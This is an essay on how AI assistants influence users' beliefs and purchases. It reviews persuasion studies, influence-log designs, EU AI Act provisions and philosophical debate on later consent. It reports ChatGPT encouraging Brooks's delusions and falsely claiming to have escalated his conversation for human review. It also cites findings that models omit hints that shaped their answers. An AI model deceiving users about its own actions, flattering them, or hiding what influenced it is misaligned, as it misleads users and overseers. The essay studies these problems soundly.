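Brooks used ChatGPT for three weeks, but most persuasion experiments last only minutes. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer one, which followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly sessions in the spring of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Each participant discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, and each session had ten messages from each side. Afterward, participants rated how strongly they stood by their initial arguments, from 1 to 100, and how much the conversation had changed their views.

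People tended to stay close to their initial positions. Those who trusted language models more reported more change, as did those who were more agreeable, were more extraverted or enjoyed effortful thinking more. Together, participants' backgrounds, psychological traits and engagement accounted for about a third of the variation in reported change (R² = 0.34).

The study's design doesn't support the word "only" in its title. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show how much their views would have changed over the same month without one. The study also relied on participants' own reports of how much their views had changed, and Wang and colleagues' product-rating study suggests that people often misjudge what has influenced them. The website encouraged skepticism by offering ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have made the models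 less persuasive than usual. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four sessions.

Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment did have a comparison group, and its covert arguments barely changed participants' opinions. Together, the two studies suggest that a few weeks of chatting with a chatbot doesn't greatly change most people's views on public issues. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomized trials of sustained chatbot use, but these measured psychological health and well-being rather than beliefs, and neither found a lasting benefit.

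None of this is much evidence about cases like Brooks's. Carrillo and colleagues collected 3,080 conversations, and only one or two would show signs of reality distortion if those signs were as common as in the Claude data. An experiment small enough to question everyone weekly will usually miss rare, severe effects. We also can't learn what happens to ordinary users from a collection of severe cases.

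A better study would repeatedly ask thousands of people about their beliefs and link the answers to their transcripts. For now, outsiders depend heavily on companies for access. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations, using its privacy-preserving analysis tool. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers. According to a Santa Clara University discussion of chatbot psychosis, Adler has warned against relying on what companies choose to publish, because they are more likely to release findings that make them look good.

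### Asking the assistant about its own influence

Few people will reread a million words, so a user might ask the assistant whether it had influenced her. Brooks tried something similar. After he realized that ChatGPT had been encouraging his delusions, it told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", then that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that the conversation was marked for human review. Futurism reported that Brooks demanded proof. None of the claims were true. Nolan writes that even Adler, after four years at OpenAI, found them so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to escalate conversations, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

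An assistant's admission that it misled someone can be just as unreliable. A model that tends to agree with its user may say it manipulated him because he suspects it did, just as it may call him a genius because he hopes he is one. Brooks's suspicion was correct, but ChatGPT's agreement added no more evidence for it than it had for his earlier hope that he was a genius.

Experiments have also found that models leave out things that influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but these models were writing out their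 reasoning as they worked, which is an easier task than looking back.

A model that looks back at an old conversation normally has only the text, with no record of the calculations behind its earlier replies, and the company may have replaced the model since. Its account of why it chose a certain argument is therefore an interpretation of the transcript, much like a human reader's. Prompting can help somewhat. Carrillo and colleagues cite research in which models recognized their own biases when asked "could you be wrong", though an agreeable model might also say yes when it had been right.

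An assistant can still help find and count passages, because the user can check the results. Ines could ask for every claim the chatbot made about the driving charge, with the date and the question she had asked just before it. If 25 of her 30 conversations began with a question about cleaner air, she would understand why the answers leaned the way they did. She should be much more skeptical if the chatbot added that it had moved her opinion by 3 points, because nothing in the transcript could support that number.

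She would do better to give the transcript to another company's model in a new conversation and ask what a skeptical reader would object to. Asking "Did this manipulate me?" would hint at the answer she expects. The second model might miss some of the same things as the first, a concern Sharma and colleagues also faced when they used Claude to judge Claude, so she should read the quoted passages herself. The transcript would not show whether the company had flagged her conversation or was testing a new version on her. She would need records that the company keeps outside the chat to find that out.

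## Influence logs for AI assistants

An influence log would link those outside records to the conversation. It would list what an assistant said or showed and when, why the system acted as it did, and what the user did next. So far, these logs exist mainly as proposals and research prototypes, each covering some of these functions.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose Ines asks an assistant to help her choose a bicycle. Her transcript would usually leave out the company's instructions to the model, any stored facts about her, and whether a shop pays the company for each sale. If the assistant searched the web, she may see a few links, but not which other pages the software fetched or what text it passed to the model.

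Options that the assistant never mentioned are the hardest to notice. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop, a transcript would have shown only a handful of the 5,495 books in the catalog.

A saved chat may also omit the advertisements that appeared beside it. *AI-Mediated Representations in Monetized Interfaces*, a technical annex from the research and governance initiative AIVO Standard, proposes that companies record an assistant's statements separately from the advertising shown at the same time. An outsider could then establish what a user saw and when. The annex deliberately does not assess whether the advertising influenced the user.

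### The reasoning ledger

*Reasoning Without Records* (2026), from the same initiative, proposed a broader record called a "reasoning ledger", which would preserve the state of the AI's reasoning at the time it influenced what someone believed or did. The paper considers ordinary logs insufficient because influence builds up over many turns, as an assistant reduces a complicated matter to a simple story and its doubts disappear. For example, an assistant might warn Ines in its second reply that battery ranges are unreliable and treat 80 km as a fact by its ninth, though each reply could look reasonable by itself.

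The paper defines the kind of record needed but does not propose a standard. AIVO has a stake in the argument, since two days later it published a note on its own recording system, *AIVO Evidentia* (2026). The system records how AI systems describe companies, so it serves businesses worried about what chatbots say about them, not chatbot users.

A software writer, Ken Alger, uses the same name for a more concrete design. Alger (2026), in *Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record*, has in mind AI agents that do things like release software, but most of the requirements would suit a shopping assistant:

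- Each entry states what triggered the decision, because people who return months later look for that first.
- It records how the system obtained each piece of evidence. A price fetched a second ago and one saved yesterday may look identical.
- It keeps the alternatives the system rejected, the evidence against its choice and anything it could not resolve.
- A correction becomes a new entry and never overwrites the old one.
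- Links between entries carry two dates, one for when something became true and one for when the system learned it.
- The ledger cannot block the action it records, so it stays independent of the decision.
- Separate software checks whether old facts still hold and brings up an entry when it becomes relevant.

The two dates matter if, for example, a manufacturer recalls a bicycle on 1 March but the assistant's data includes the recall only from 20 March. If the log showed only the recall date, the assistant would seem to have ignored the recall when it recommended the bicycle on 12 March.

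Alger wants the ledger to include only alternatives that were an explicit part of the process, not the model's private deliberation. That seems right, because models' accounts of their own reasoning often omit what influenced them. Alger also makes rejected alternatives optional for minor decisions, which is harder to accept in a record of influence. Many small purchases can add up to a large effect, and users would need the rejected options to see it.

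### Which sources shaped the answer

In *Visible Reasoning*, Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026) built a panel that ranks the sources behind an assistant's recommendation. A user can exclude a source and run the request again. The researchers work at Amazon Web Services, and their test assistant ran on Claude 3 Sonnet.

The software converts each source, the model's intermediate steps and the final answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares them to score each source. The score is weighted 40% on the source's similarity to the answer, 30% on its average similarity to the steps, 20% on the share of steps that resemble it and 10% on a measure of how directly it fed into the answer. If there were no intermediate steps, the weights are 80% for similarity to the answer and 20% for directness.

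In one test, the assistant recommended a career as a policy analyst to a fictional mathematics graduate whose social media showed an interest in politics. The social media profile had a similarity of 0.68 and the maximum directness of 1, so its score was 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.74, the highest of five sources. When the researchers excluded the profile, the assistant recommended data science instead.

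The researchers say that the scores measure similarity of content, not cause, so a score of 0.74 does not mean that the profile caused 74% of the recommendation. Under the simplified formula, even an irrelevant source would get 0.20 for being direct. In a second test, about investing in Nvidia, all four sources scored between 0.66 and 0.70, so their order means little.

To check the ranking, the team removed the highest-ranked source and then the lowest-ranked one in three scenarios. The new answer's similarity to the original was 0.72–0.78 without the top source and 0.89–0.93 without the bottom one. This supports the ranking, but with only three comparisons on made-up data. The team did not report how much the answers varied when they removed nothing.

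Fifty people tried the panel, half professionals who had developed chatbots and half computing students. Forty-six gave a thumbs up when asked whether the ranking had helped them understand and trust the recommendation. The other four, all students, found the score breakdown hard to interpret. People without technical training would probably struggle more. Nobody used a version without the panel, and the question combined understanding with trust, so a panel that made people trust bad advice could have scored just as well.

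The rerun seems more valuable than the score because it shows how the assistant answers without a given piece of information. Ines could exclude a stored fact about her commute and see whether the assistant still suggested an electric bicycle. She should repeat the test several times, since answers vary by chance. Even then, the test would not show what she would have bought if the assistant had answered differently.

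### When the assistant stayed silent

An assistant that follows a person's work can also influence her by saying nothing. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) introduces SpotMe, a browser extension that watches the screen, listens to the user and tracks her mouse and keyboard. Every 15 seconds, a language model reviews the previous 30 seconds and decides whether to help, offer help or stay silent.

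Each entry in SpotMe's audit panel lists the visual and audio input, what the system inferred the user was doing, what help it considered, and why it did or didn't step in. In the researchers' example, a user says that 70% of incidents involved Black people while the chart shows 35%. The entry for SpotMe's correction includes both figures and the position of the cursor. The panel also records when SpotMe would have offered a type of help that the user has switched off. To keep the list manageable, the system leaves out repeated decisions to stay silent when nothing has changed.

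Sixteen people used SpotMe for about 90 minutes each while exploring data on fatal police encounters in the United States. Before they opened the panel, some mistook its silences for lag. Afterward, all 16 rated their agreement at 5 or higher out of 7 that seeing when it had stayed silent helped them understand its decisions. Five disagreed with a decision or part of its justification. Five also could not tell how SpotMe had inferred their state of mind from their behavior, and one asked, "How would it know I'm confused?"

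These ratings measure how well people felt they understood SpotMe, and they could have been wrong. The explanations apparently come from the same model that made the decisions, so a log should label them as the model's account rather than as established causes. The panel can include a decision to stay silent only if the system evaluated whether to speak. If it never evaluated whether to mention a cheaper bicycle, there is no decision to record, though a list of the products it retrieved might still reveal the omission.

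### Who introduced each goal

One of SpotMe's users worried that its suggestions about what to explore next could set an agenda. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a tool that traces this kind of influence. It identifies what a user wants to produce, such as a day's itinerary for Manhattan, and breaks that goal into requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch. A language model then identifies whether the user or the AI introduced, revised or deleted each requirement, and whether the other's earlier messages had prompted it. The tool combines these results to estimate how much each contributed. The researchers checked samples by hand and estimated its accuracy at above 90%.

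CoTrace was applied to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models did nearly all of the execution but only 11–26% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the task. They seldom set the overall aim and contributed more to the details, introducing 47% of the individual requirements in data analysis. Users also added requirements after the assistant had produced something, because a draft often made them think of changes.

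An assistant seems to have considerably more influence when the user's request is vague. In simulations where language models played both sides, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user gave vague instructions. By that logic, Ines's assistant would have far more room to shape the decision if Ines asked for "something for getting to work" than if the request included a list of features and a budget.

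Ten frequent AI users planned trips with an assistant and then looked at CoTrace's analysis of their conversations. Their ratings of their own contribution to carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. This appears to be the paper's headline shift of "nearly 2 points", although it concerns execution, not goals. Ratings of their own role in shaping the goals changed by an average of one point, but some rose and others fell, so the net rise was only 0.2.

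Nine of the ten participants said they had noticed something new, and one remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". But the researchers acknowledge that participants may have just adjusted their ratings toward the numbers on the screen. In a separate test, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used the tool to review the same student's use of AI. They evidently agreed on what the log showed, but one gave the student's work 0 and the other kept the original score of 100.

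### A log entry for one purchase

Put together, these designs cover most of what Ines would need. Suppose she asks for a commuter bicycle under €800 and half an hour later buys an electric one for €1,350. An invented log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Fact or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 12 March, 19:04: Ines asks for a commuter bicycle under €800 | Observed |
| Company's instructions | Prefer partner shops when products are comparable | Observed |
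| Payment | Partner shops pay the company 4% of each sale, here €54 | Observed |
| Stored memory | "Commutes 6 km uphill", saved 9 January, included in the model's input | Observed |
| Sources | Nine bicycles from a product database, with prices saved the day before | Observed |
| Options shown | Three electric bicycles, all from partner shops | Observed |
| Options not mentioned | Six, including an ordinary commuter bicycle at €740 | Observed |
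| Origin of requirements | Ines: commuting, €800 limit. Assistant: electric motor. Ines, after the assistant's suggestion: higher budget | Estimate by a classifier |
| Silence | The system considered saying that the battery is fixed to the frame, but did not | Observed |
| Reason for silence | "User did not ask about charging" | Estimate: the model's own account |
| Reruns | The €740 bicycle appeared in 1 of 10 reruns with the partner-shop rule and 7 of 10 without it | Observed results, used to estimate the rule's effect on the answer |
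| User's action | 19:34: Ines buys an electric bicycle for €1,350 | Observed |
| Effect on spending | In a randomized test, shoppers spent €40 more per bicycle with the rule (95% interval €10–€70) | Estimate for a group, not for Ines |

"Observed" here means that the company's software can record the field directly, but this doesn't guarantee that the company recorded it honestly. For example, the company can observe that the model received the stored memory about her commute, but it can only estimate whether that memory led the model to suggest an electric bicycle.

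Ines learns from the entry that a cheaper option existed, that the company had a financial reason to prefer the others, and that the idea of a motor probably came from the assistant. She could have found only the last of these in her transcript. She paid €550 more than her original limit, but the entry does not show that the assistant cost her that money, because she may have decided that a motor was worth it on a hill.

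A monthly summary could reveal patterns that no single entry would show:

- Observed: Ines made nine purchases through the assistant, for €1,960 in total. She set a budget for five and exceeded it in three.
- Observed: the assistant retrieved 120 products, 48 of them (40%) from partner shops. It showed her 40 products, 28 of them (70%) from partner shops.
- Estimate: without the partner-shop rule, about 45% of the products shown would have come from those shops.
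- Estimate: the assistant introduced a requirement that raised the price in about four of the nine purchases.

The share might have jumped from 40% to 70% because partner shops offer better products. The reruns help to test this explanation, and they suggest that the rule accounts for most of the gap. The last estimate is less certain because it is based on only nine purchases, so one or two mistakes by the classifier would change it considerably.

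### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but not for the benefit of users like Ines. The logs must help to identify risks and major changes, and to monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. It does not require any log to record sponsorship or rejected options.

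Organizations that use a high-risk system in their work, which the Act calls deployers, must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 12 gives providers, deployers and regulators records they can use, but it does not entitle the people affected to see them.

Most everyday assistants fall outside these rules. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, so a chatbot that a campaign built to win a referendum on the driving charge would count as high-risk. A shopping assistant or a general assistant that Ines asks about the charge normally would not, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

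The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation after a deployer uses an AI system's output to make a decision about them. It covers most systems listed in Annex III. A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank used AI to refuse Ines a loan for the bicycle, she might be able to invoke Article 86. The article does not cover her choice of the bicycle, because she made that decision herself. The research program AlgoSoc points out that the right matters only where the GDPR does not already entitle the person to an explanation.

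The ban on manipulation in Article 5 is broader because it covers AI systems of any risk class. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. Since a regulator has to show that the person would otherwise have decided differently, an influence log could be useful evidence. But buying an expensive bicycle that she enjoys riding would hardly count as significant harm to Ines, and the article does not require a company to notify the people it manipulated.

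The European Union postponed the logging rules in an amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the rules were due to apply.

| Provision | Who gets the information | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5: ban on manipulative techniques | Nobody automatically | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 50: chatbots must disclose that they are AI | The user, during the conversation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
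| Articles 12 and 26: logs for Annex III systems | Providers, deployers and regulators | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for AI in regulated products | Providers, deployers and regulators | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86: right to an explanation | The person affected, on request | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so until December 2027 a company might argue that no system yet qualifies as high-risk. Even after that, the logging rules will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly.

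The amendment also gave new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. It now has sole responsibility for most assistants whose maker also built the underlying model, which would generally include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can order a company to keep the data needed to check compliance and can appoint independent auditors. In a manipulation case, it could therefore order a company to preserve logs even for an assistant that Article 12 doesn't cover. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, and these powers don't require it to show Ines her own log.

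### A record of how to persuade someone

The log fields that would help Ines understand how she was influenced would also help anyone who wanted to influence her again. Her log might show that she ignores environmental arguments but raises her budget when somebody mentions hills. A company could use that to sell her something else, and a thief or a hostile ex-partner could learn a lot about her from the log.

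Logs can add privacy risks even though, as their defenders can point out, the company already has much of the information in them. A log can preserve rejected options, guesses about the user's state of mind and results of reruns that might not otherwise survive, and a single organized file is easier to search or steal than scattered records. One of SpotMe's users wanted it to filter out personal conversations with her husband if he came into the room. Others changed how they clicked or asked questions once they knew what the system noticed, so a log may also alter the behavior it records.

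Keeping the log on the user's own device would reduce the risk. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes a prototype that lets users choose what is logged by editing a file. Each time its AI agent reviews a person's sleep reminders, it logs which period of data it examined, any important patterns it found, and what it decided about each reminder and why. One of the researchers tested the prototype on their own data, which shows that the design can work but not that ordinary people would manage it.

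If the conversation is stored only on Ines's phone, she could lose it with the phone, and she would have no independent way to prove that her copy was genuine. *The Amplifier Effect* (2026), a paper on compliance software, recommends storing the model's instructions and a hash of each output. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one word changes the code. A possible compromise is for the company to keep the hashes while Ines keeps the conversation, so that she could later prove what the assistant had said.

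### Getting people to read it

Most people would probably ignore a file with hundreds of entries. The two teaching assistants who tested CoTrace said that reading raw conversations took a long time or drew their attention to the beginning. General warnings are not an easy substitute for a log. Wang and colleagues doubt that making users more skeptical would help, because the people they studied were already skeptical of AI summaries.

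It might be better to alert users only when something unusual happens. The assistant could notify Ines when a purchase exceeds her stated budget by more than 25%, or when partner products make up a larger share of the products it shows than of those it retrieved, by more than 20 percentage points. Her bicycle was 69% over budget, and the gap in March was 30 percentage points, so she would get both alerts.

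Timing matters as much as the threshold. Consumers in the EU generally have 14 days after delivery to return an online purchase. If Ines's bicycle arrived on 14 March, a summary on 31 March would come too late, but an alert on the day of purchase would leave her plenty of time. Alger argues that software should show people a record when they are about to act on the matter it concerns, because people don't look for records they have never needed. For instance, the log entry could appear when Ines opens the shop's returns page.

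Thresholds can also mislead users. A company could keep its tilt at 19 points and never trigger an alert, and users might assume nothing is wrong. Regulators or users should therefore set the thresholds, and the monthly figures should remain available even when they don't trigger an alert.

### Checking the company's account

The company that influenced Ines would also write the record of that influence. It could alter an entry later, leave out an embarrassing field or describe a paid preference as a judgment of quality. Anbalagan and colleagues partly address this by separating the software that scores the sources from the model that gives the advice. This guards against the model describing itself too favorably, but the same company could still control both.

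Technical safeguards work best against later alterations. The IETF's *AIVS* (2026), a draft specification for recording what AI agents do, links log entries in a chain. Each entry contains a hash that depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the later links. If someone outside the company also holds a copy of the latest hash, the company can't rebuild the whole chain undetected. However, the chain can't reveal whether an entry was false when it was first recorded.

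Outside auditors would need evidence from outside the log to catch false entries. They could make purchases through test accounts, save everything on the screen and compare it with the company's log entries. They could also check the payment field against the company's contracts with shops, and rerun a sample of requests with and without the partner-shop rule. Test accounts could show whether the observed fields were accurate, but not how a real user's opinions had changed.

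Someone other than the company should choose these auditors, because the evidence in the first DSA audits was thin. The AI Office can appoint its own auditors and recover its costs from a company that breaks the rules. But its auditors check compliance with the AI Act, which does not require a shopping assistant to keep an influence log. They could ask for such records while investigating manipulation, but could not fault a company for never creating them.

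## Whether disclosure afterward can make influence legitimate

An accurate influence log could show Ines that her assistant favored shops that paid the company. Suppose she reads it and says she doesn't mind, because she likes the bicycle. She may not complain, but it is unclear whether her approval makes the company's conduct acceptable. Philosophers have debated this question mainly in discussing paternalism, which means interfering with people's freedom for their own good. Doctors face a practical version of the question when they test treatments on unconscious patients.

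### Why permission normally comes first

Consent lets one person do to another what would otherwise be wrong. For example, a patient's permission makes an operation treatment rather than assault. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, draws on earlier critics to argue that consent can do this only if it comes before the act. A right that depends on consent lets a person control what others may do to her, and protects her even from someone who thinks overriding her would do more good. If approval could come later, she would have little protection in the meantime.

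Gunderson borrows an example from the philosopher Tziporah Kasachkoff. If someone steals your property and you later approve, your approval can't turn the theft into borrowing. Approval after the fact is closer to forgiveness than to consent. On this view, Ines's approval could be a good reason for her to drop the matter, but forgiving the company implies that it did something wrong.

Van De Veer (1979) similarly objected in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* that a person keeps a right until she gives it up, so her consent on Friday can't explain why someone was free to ignore the right on Monday. In a later book, he imagined a gang that knocks a traveler out, causing him to miss a plane that explodes. The traveler may be very glad he missed it and still think the gang wronged him.

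If later approval could make influence legitimate, a company that expected most users to approve would have an incentive to influence everyone first and ask afterward. Users who would have refused would lose the chance to do so, even if the company could easily have asked them beforehand.

### The case for later consent

The modern defense of later consent began with a remark about children in Dworkin's *Paternalism*, an essay from the early 1970s. Dworkin observes that parents may restrict children who can't yet judge their own interests, but that this power has a moral limit. The parents are making a "wager" that the child will eventually see that they were right. He calls this later agreement "future-oriented consent" because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than what she welcomes now.

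Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea to adults and made actual consent the basis of justified paternalism. Under Carter's rule, which Van De Veer quotes, a person can consent explicitly before or after the interference. It is also enough if she is disposed to consent afterward, either when asked or when she learns a relevant fact. The last case resembles a debriefing, since her agreement depends on information she did not have at the time.

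John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge fits the rule well. An official grabs a man who doesn't know that the bridge he is about to step onto may collapse. The man is angry until he hears why, and then he doesn't mind. But Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that Mill allowed the official to grab him only if there was no time to warn him. The operator of Ines's feed doesn't meet that condition, because it had 18 months to warn her.

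In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) responds to critics of the idea by distinguishing consent from gratitude. People often consent to things they don't want, such as going to a friend's favorite restaurant instead of their own. Chwang takes consenting to something to mean not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You can be glad to be rid of the scorpion and still want the prankster to pay for the bag.

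If Chwang is right, companies would do better to ask users whether they give up any claim against the company, now that they know what it did, than to ask whether they are satisfied. Ines can love her bicycle and still want compensation for being steered, or regret buying it without blaming anyone for steering her. But users can only give up a claim if they have one, and many users of feeds and assistants don't.

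Critics also object that if later consent can justify an act, whether the act was right depends on luck, since lightning might kill the person before she can approve. Chwang replies that luck affects prior consent too, because a surgeon may operate in good faith after being tricked into believing that the patient agreed. We can judge these cases by what actually happened or by what the person acting could reasonably expect, but we should use the same standard for both.

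This reply seems sound, but it limits what disclosure afterward can do. If legitimacy depends on reasonable expectation, then before a company influences users, it needs good evidence that they will approve. Disclosure would then only check whether the company had guessed correctly. A company that had no idea how people would react could not make its influence legitimate by finding out later that most of them were content.

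### What emergency medicine allows

A patient arrives at a hospital unconscious with a brain injury, and researchers want to test a treatment that must start within minutes. Under deferred consent, they enroll and treat the patient first, then ask her or a relative for consent when they can. Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for this in *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research*: even short delays can harm patients, and approaching relatives in the worst moments of an emergency may harm them too.

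When researchers seek a patient's consent after a clinical study has begun, they have usually already assigned the treatment, given it and collected data. The consent therefore generally covers further data collection, according to *Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research*. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research in Patients* notes that the practice is also called "consent to continued participation". The patient decides whether to stay in the study, but her signature doesn't authorize the treatment she has already received.

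Other safeguards have to justify that injection. An ethics committee must approve the plan and its criteria in advance, and the patient must be unable to decide. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, a systematic review of attitudes, concludes that people would find the practice most acceptable when the research carries little risk, the treatment has to start quickly and the patient might benefit.

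The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) describes a "narrow exception" to informed consent for some emergency research. Individual patients can't be told about the study beforehand, but researchers must consult the communities from which patients will come and announce the study publicly before it starts. They must then inform the patient or a relative as soon as feasible.

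Ines's feed meets almost none of these conditions. She was awake, the operator had plenty of time to ask, no independent committee had reviewed the ranking, and much of the benefit went to the company. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) proposes AI Subject Review Boards, modeled on the boards that review academic research. These could fill part of the gap by approving or rejecting a type of influence before anyone encountered it. Cheong defines AI manipulation by the user's lack of full awareness or informed consent, whatever the company intended. Telling Ines afterward could fix that from then on, but the feed would already have influenced her without her full awareness or informed consent.

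### When the influence produces the approval

Carter addressed the most serious difficulty by adding the condition that the interference itself must not cause the later consent. In *Autonomy and Paternalism*, a thesis on the debate, Phipps-Morgan (2012) explains that this condition rules out brainwashing the person, distorting her desires or beliefs, and withholding relevant information to get her approval.

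Taken literally, the condition may exclude too much. Good parents teach their children the values by which the children later approve of their upbringing. Chwang thinks the difference lies in the route from the act to the approval. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, while the man who hears that the bridge might collapse uses his. But Chwang deliberately leaves open exactly which routes are acceptable, so a feed that combines sound arguments about air quality with frightening videos would be hard to classify.

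Chwang also points out that brainwashing can invalidate prior consent, so mind control is not an objection to later consent in particular. That is true in principle, but later consent is more vulnerable. To corrupt a person's consent in advance, someone has to manipulate her separately. When she consents afterward, the influence she is evaluating may already have corrupted her judgment.

Suppose a company plans to change 100 users' feeds in a way that will gradually shift their political views. It describes the change to them, and 30 say they would accept it. The company changes all 100 feeds anyway. A year later, it tells the users everything it did, and 80 approve.

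The extra 50 approvals are a net figure. At least 50 of the 70 people who would have refused must have changed their minds. All 70 may have done so, in which case 20 of the original 30 have turned against the change. The totals are the same either way, so the company would have to keep each person's answers to tell these cases apart.

To learn where the new approvals came from, it would need more groups of 100 similar people. The results might look like this:

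| Group | Approve |
|---|---|
| Asked beforehand, with a short description | 30 |
| Never had the changed feed, but read the full disclosure | 45 |
| Had the changed feed, then read the full disclosure | 80 |
| Had both, then three months of a balanced feed before answering | 60 |

Fuller information accounts for 15 of the extra 50 approvals, because people who had only read the disclosure were that much more favorable. This is the most defensible part of the increase. The other 35 come from living with the changed feed. Twenty of those disappear after three months of a balanced feed, which suggests they depended on continued exposure. The last 15 could come from people who had learned something worthwhile or whose standards the feed had permanently changed. The experiment on X found that a feed's effects can persist after people switch it off, so lasting approval isn't necessarily independent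 of the feed.

The company could push another 100 people in the opposite political direction. If 80 of them approved too, people would be approving of whichever direction the feed had pushed them, and their approval wouldn't be evidence that either direction was good for anyone.

People's approval of an influence is evidence that it was beneficial only if they approve of beneficial influences more often than harmful ones. Suppose 80% of people approve of a beneficial influence and 60% approve of a harmful one. If the two are equally likely beforehand, one person's approval raises the chance that the influence was beneficial from 50% to 57% (80 out of 140), while one person's objection lowers it to 33% (20 out of 60). In this example, a company would learn more from an objection than from an approval. It also couldn't count each approval as independent evidence, because the same influence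 had worked on everyone.

Users in Sharma and colleagues' study rated potentially distorting conversations favorably, so the real ratio may sometimes be worse. But those users were rating replies they liked, and no one had explained the influence to them.

The extra 50 approvals prove that at least 50 people who would have said no now say yes. They don't show that the company had permission. Even if all 50 of those people had excellent reasons, they couldn't consent for the 20 who still object.

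### Which of a person's preferences should count

In this example, a person's earlier and later selves disagree. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the company had trained the assistant to maximize her eventual satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

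Judging influence by later approval favors the preferences Alice ends up with over the ones she started with. Requiring consent in advance can go wrong too, because it favors her initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that always served his initial preferences might encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

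In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. He would consent beforehand and object afterward, the reverse of the usual problem, so prior consent doesn't guarantee that he will accept the result.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. They compare eight ways of choosing among those preferences and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, but such caution often leaves doing nothing as the only option.

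Requiring approval both before and after would be demanding. Of the 100 users, between 10 and 30 would qualify, depending on how many of the original 30 still approved. The company would have to leave everyone else's feed alone, including the feeds of people who would have been grateful for the change.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer but are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even though they have no theory of which wishes count. That is encouraging, but a friend usually knows the person well and has no financial stake in the result.

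### Would she reject the belief if she knew its history?

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman proposed judging a desire by how it developed rather than by whether the person approves of it now. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may inhibit it. The same test could apply to beliefs.

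The test gives sensible answers in simple cases. If Ines learns that her feed showed her posts about the driving charge because she likes cycling videos, she may not mind. If she learns that an AI account invented the baker whose story persuaded her, she will probably wish she had resisted. Disclosure is important to the test because she can't assess how her belief developed unless somebody tells her about the mechanism.

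The test is less helpful when the influence has changed how a person reflects. Bob, from Carroll and colleagues' earlier example, may look back after becoming a conspiracy theorist and see only good evidence in the videos that converted him. Christman could reply that something is inhibiting Bob's reflection. But then someone else has to decide whether Bob is reflecting properly, and Bob's own answer no longer settles the matter.

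Gradual influence complicates the test too, because Ines would have to judge its whole course rather than each post. She may also reject how she came to a belief and still have good reason to keep it, for instance if traffic studies later convince her that the charge works. As with the books in the debriefing experiment, keeping the belief wouldn't mean she approves of how the system influenced her.

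### Could the company have announced it?

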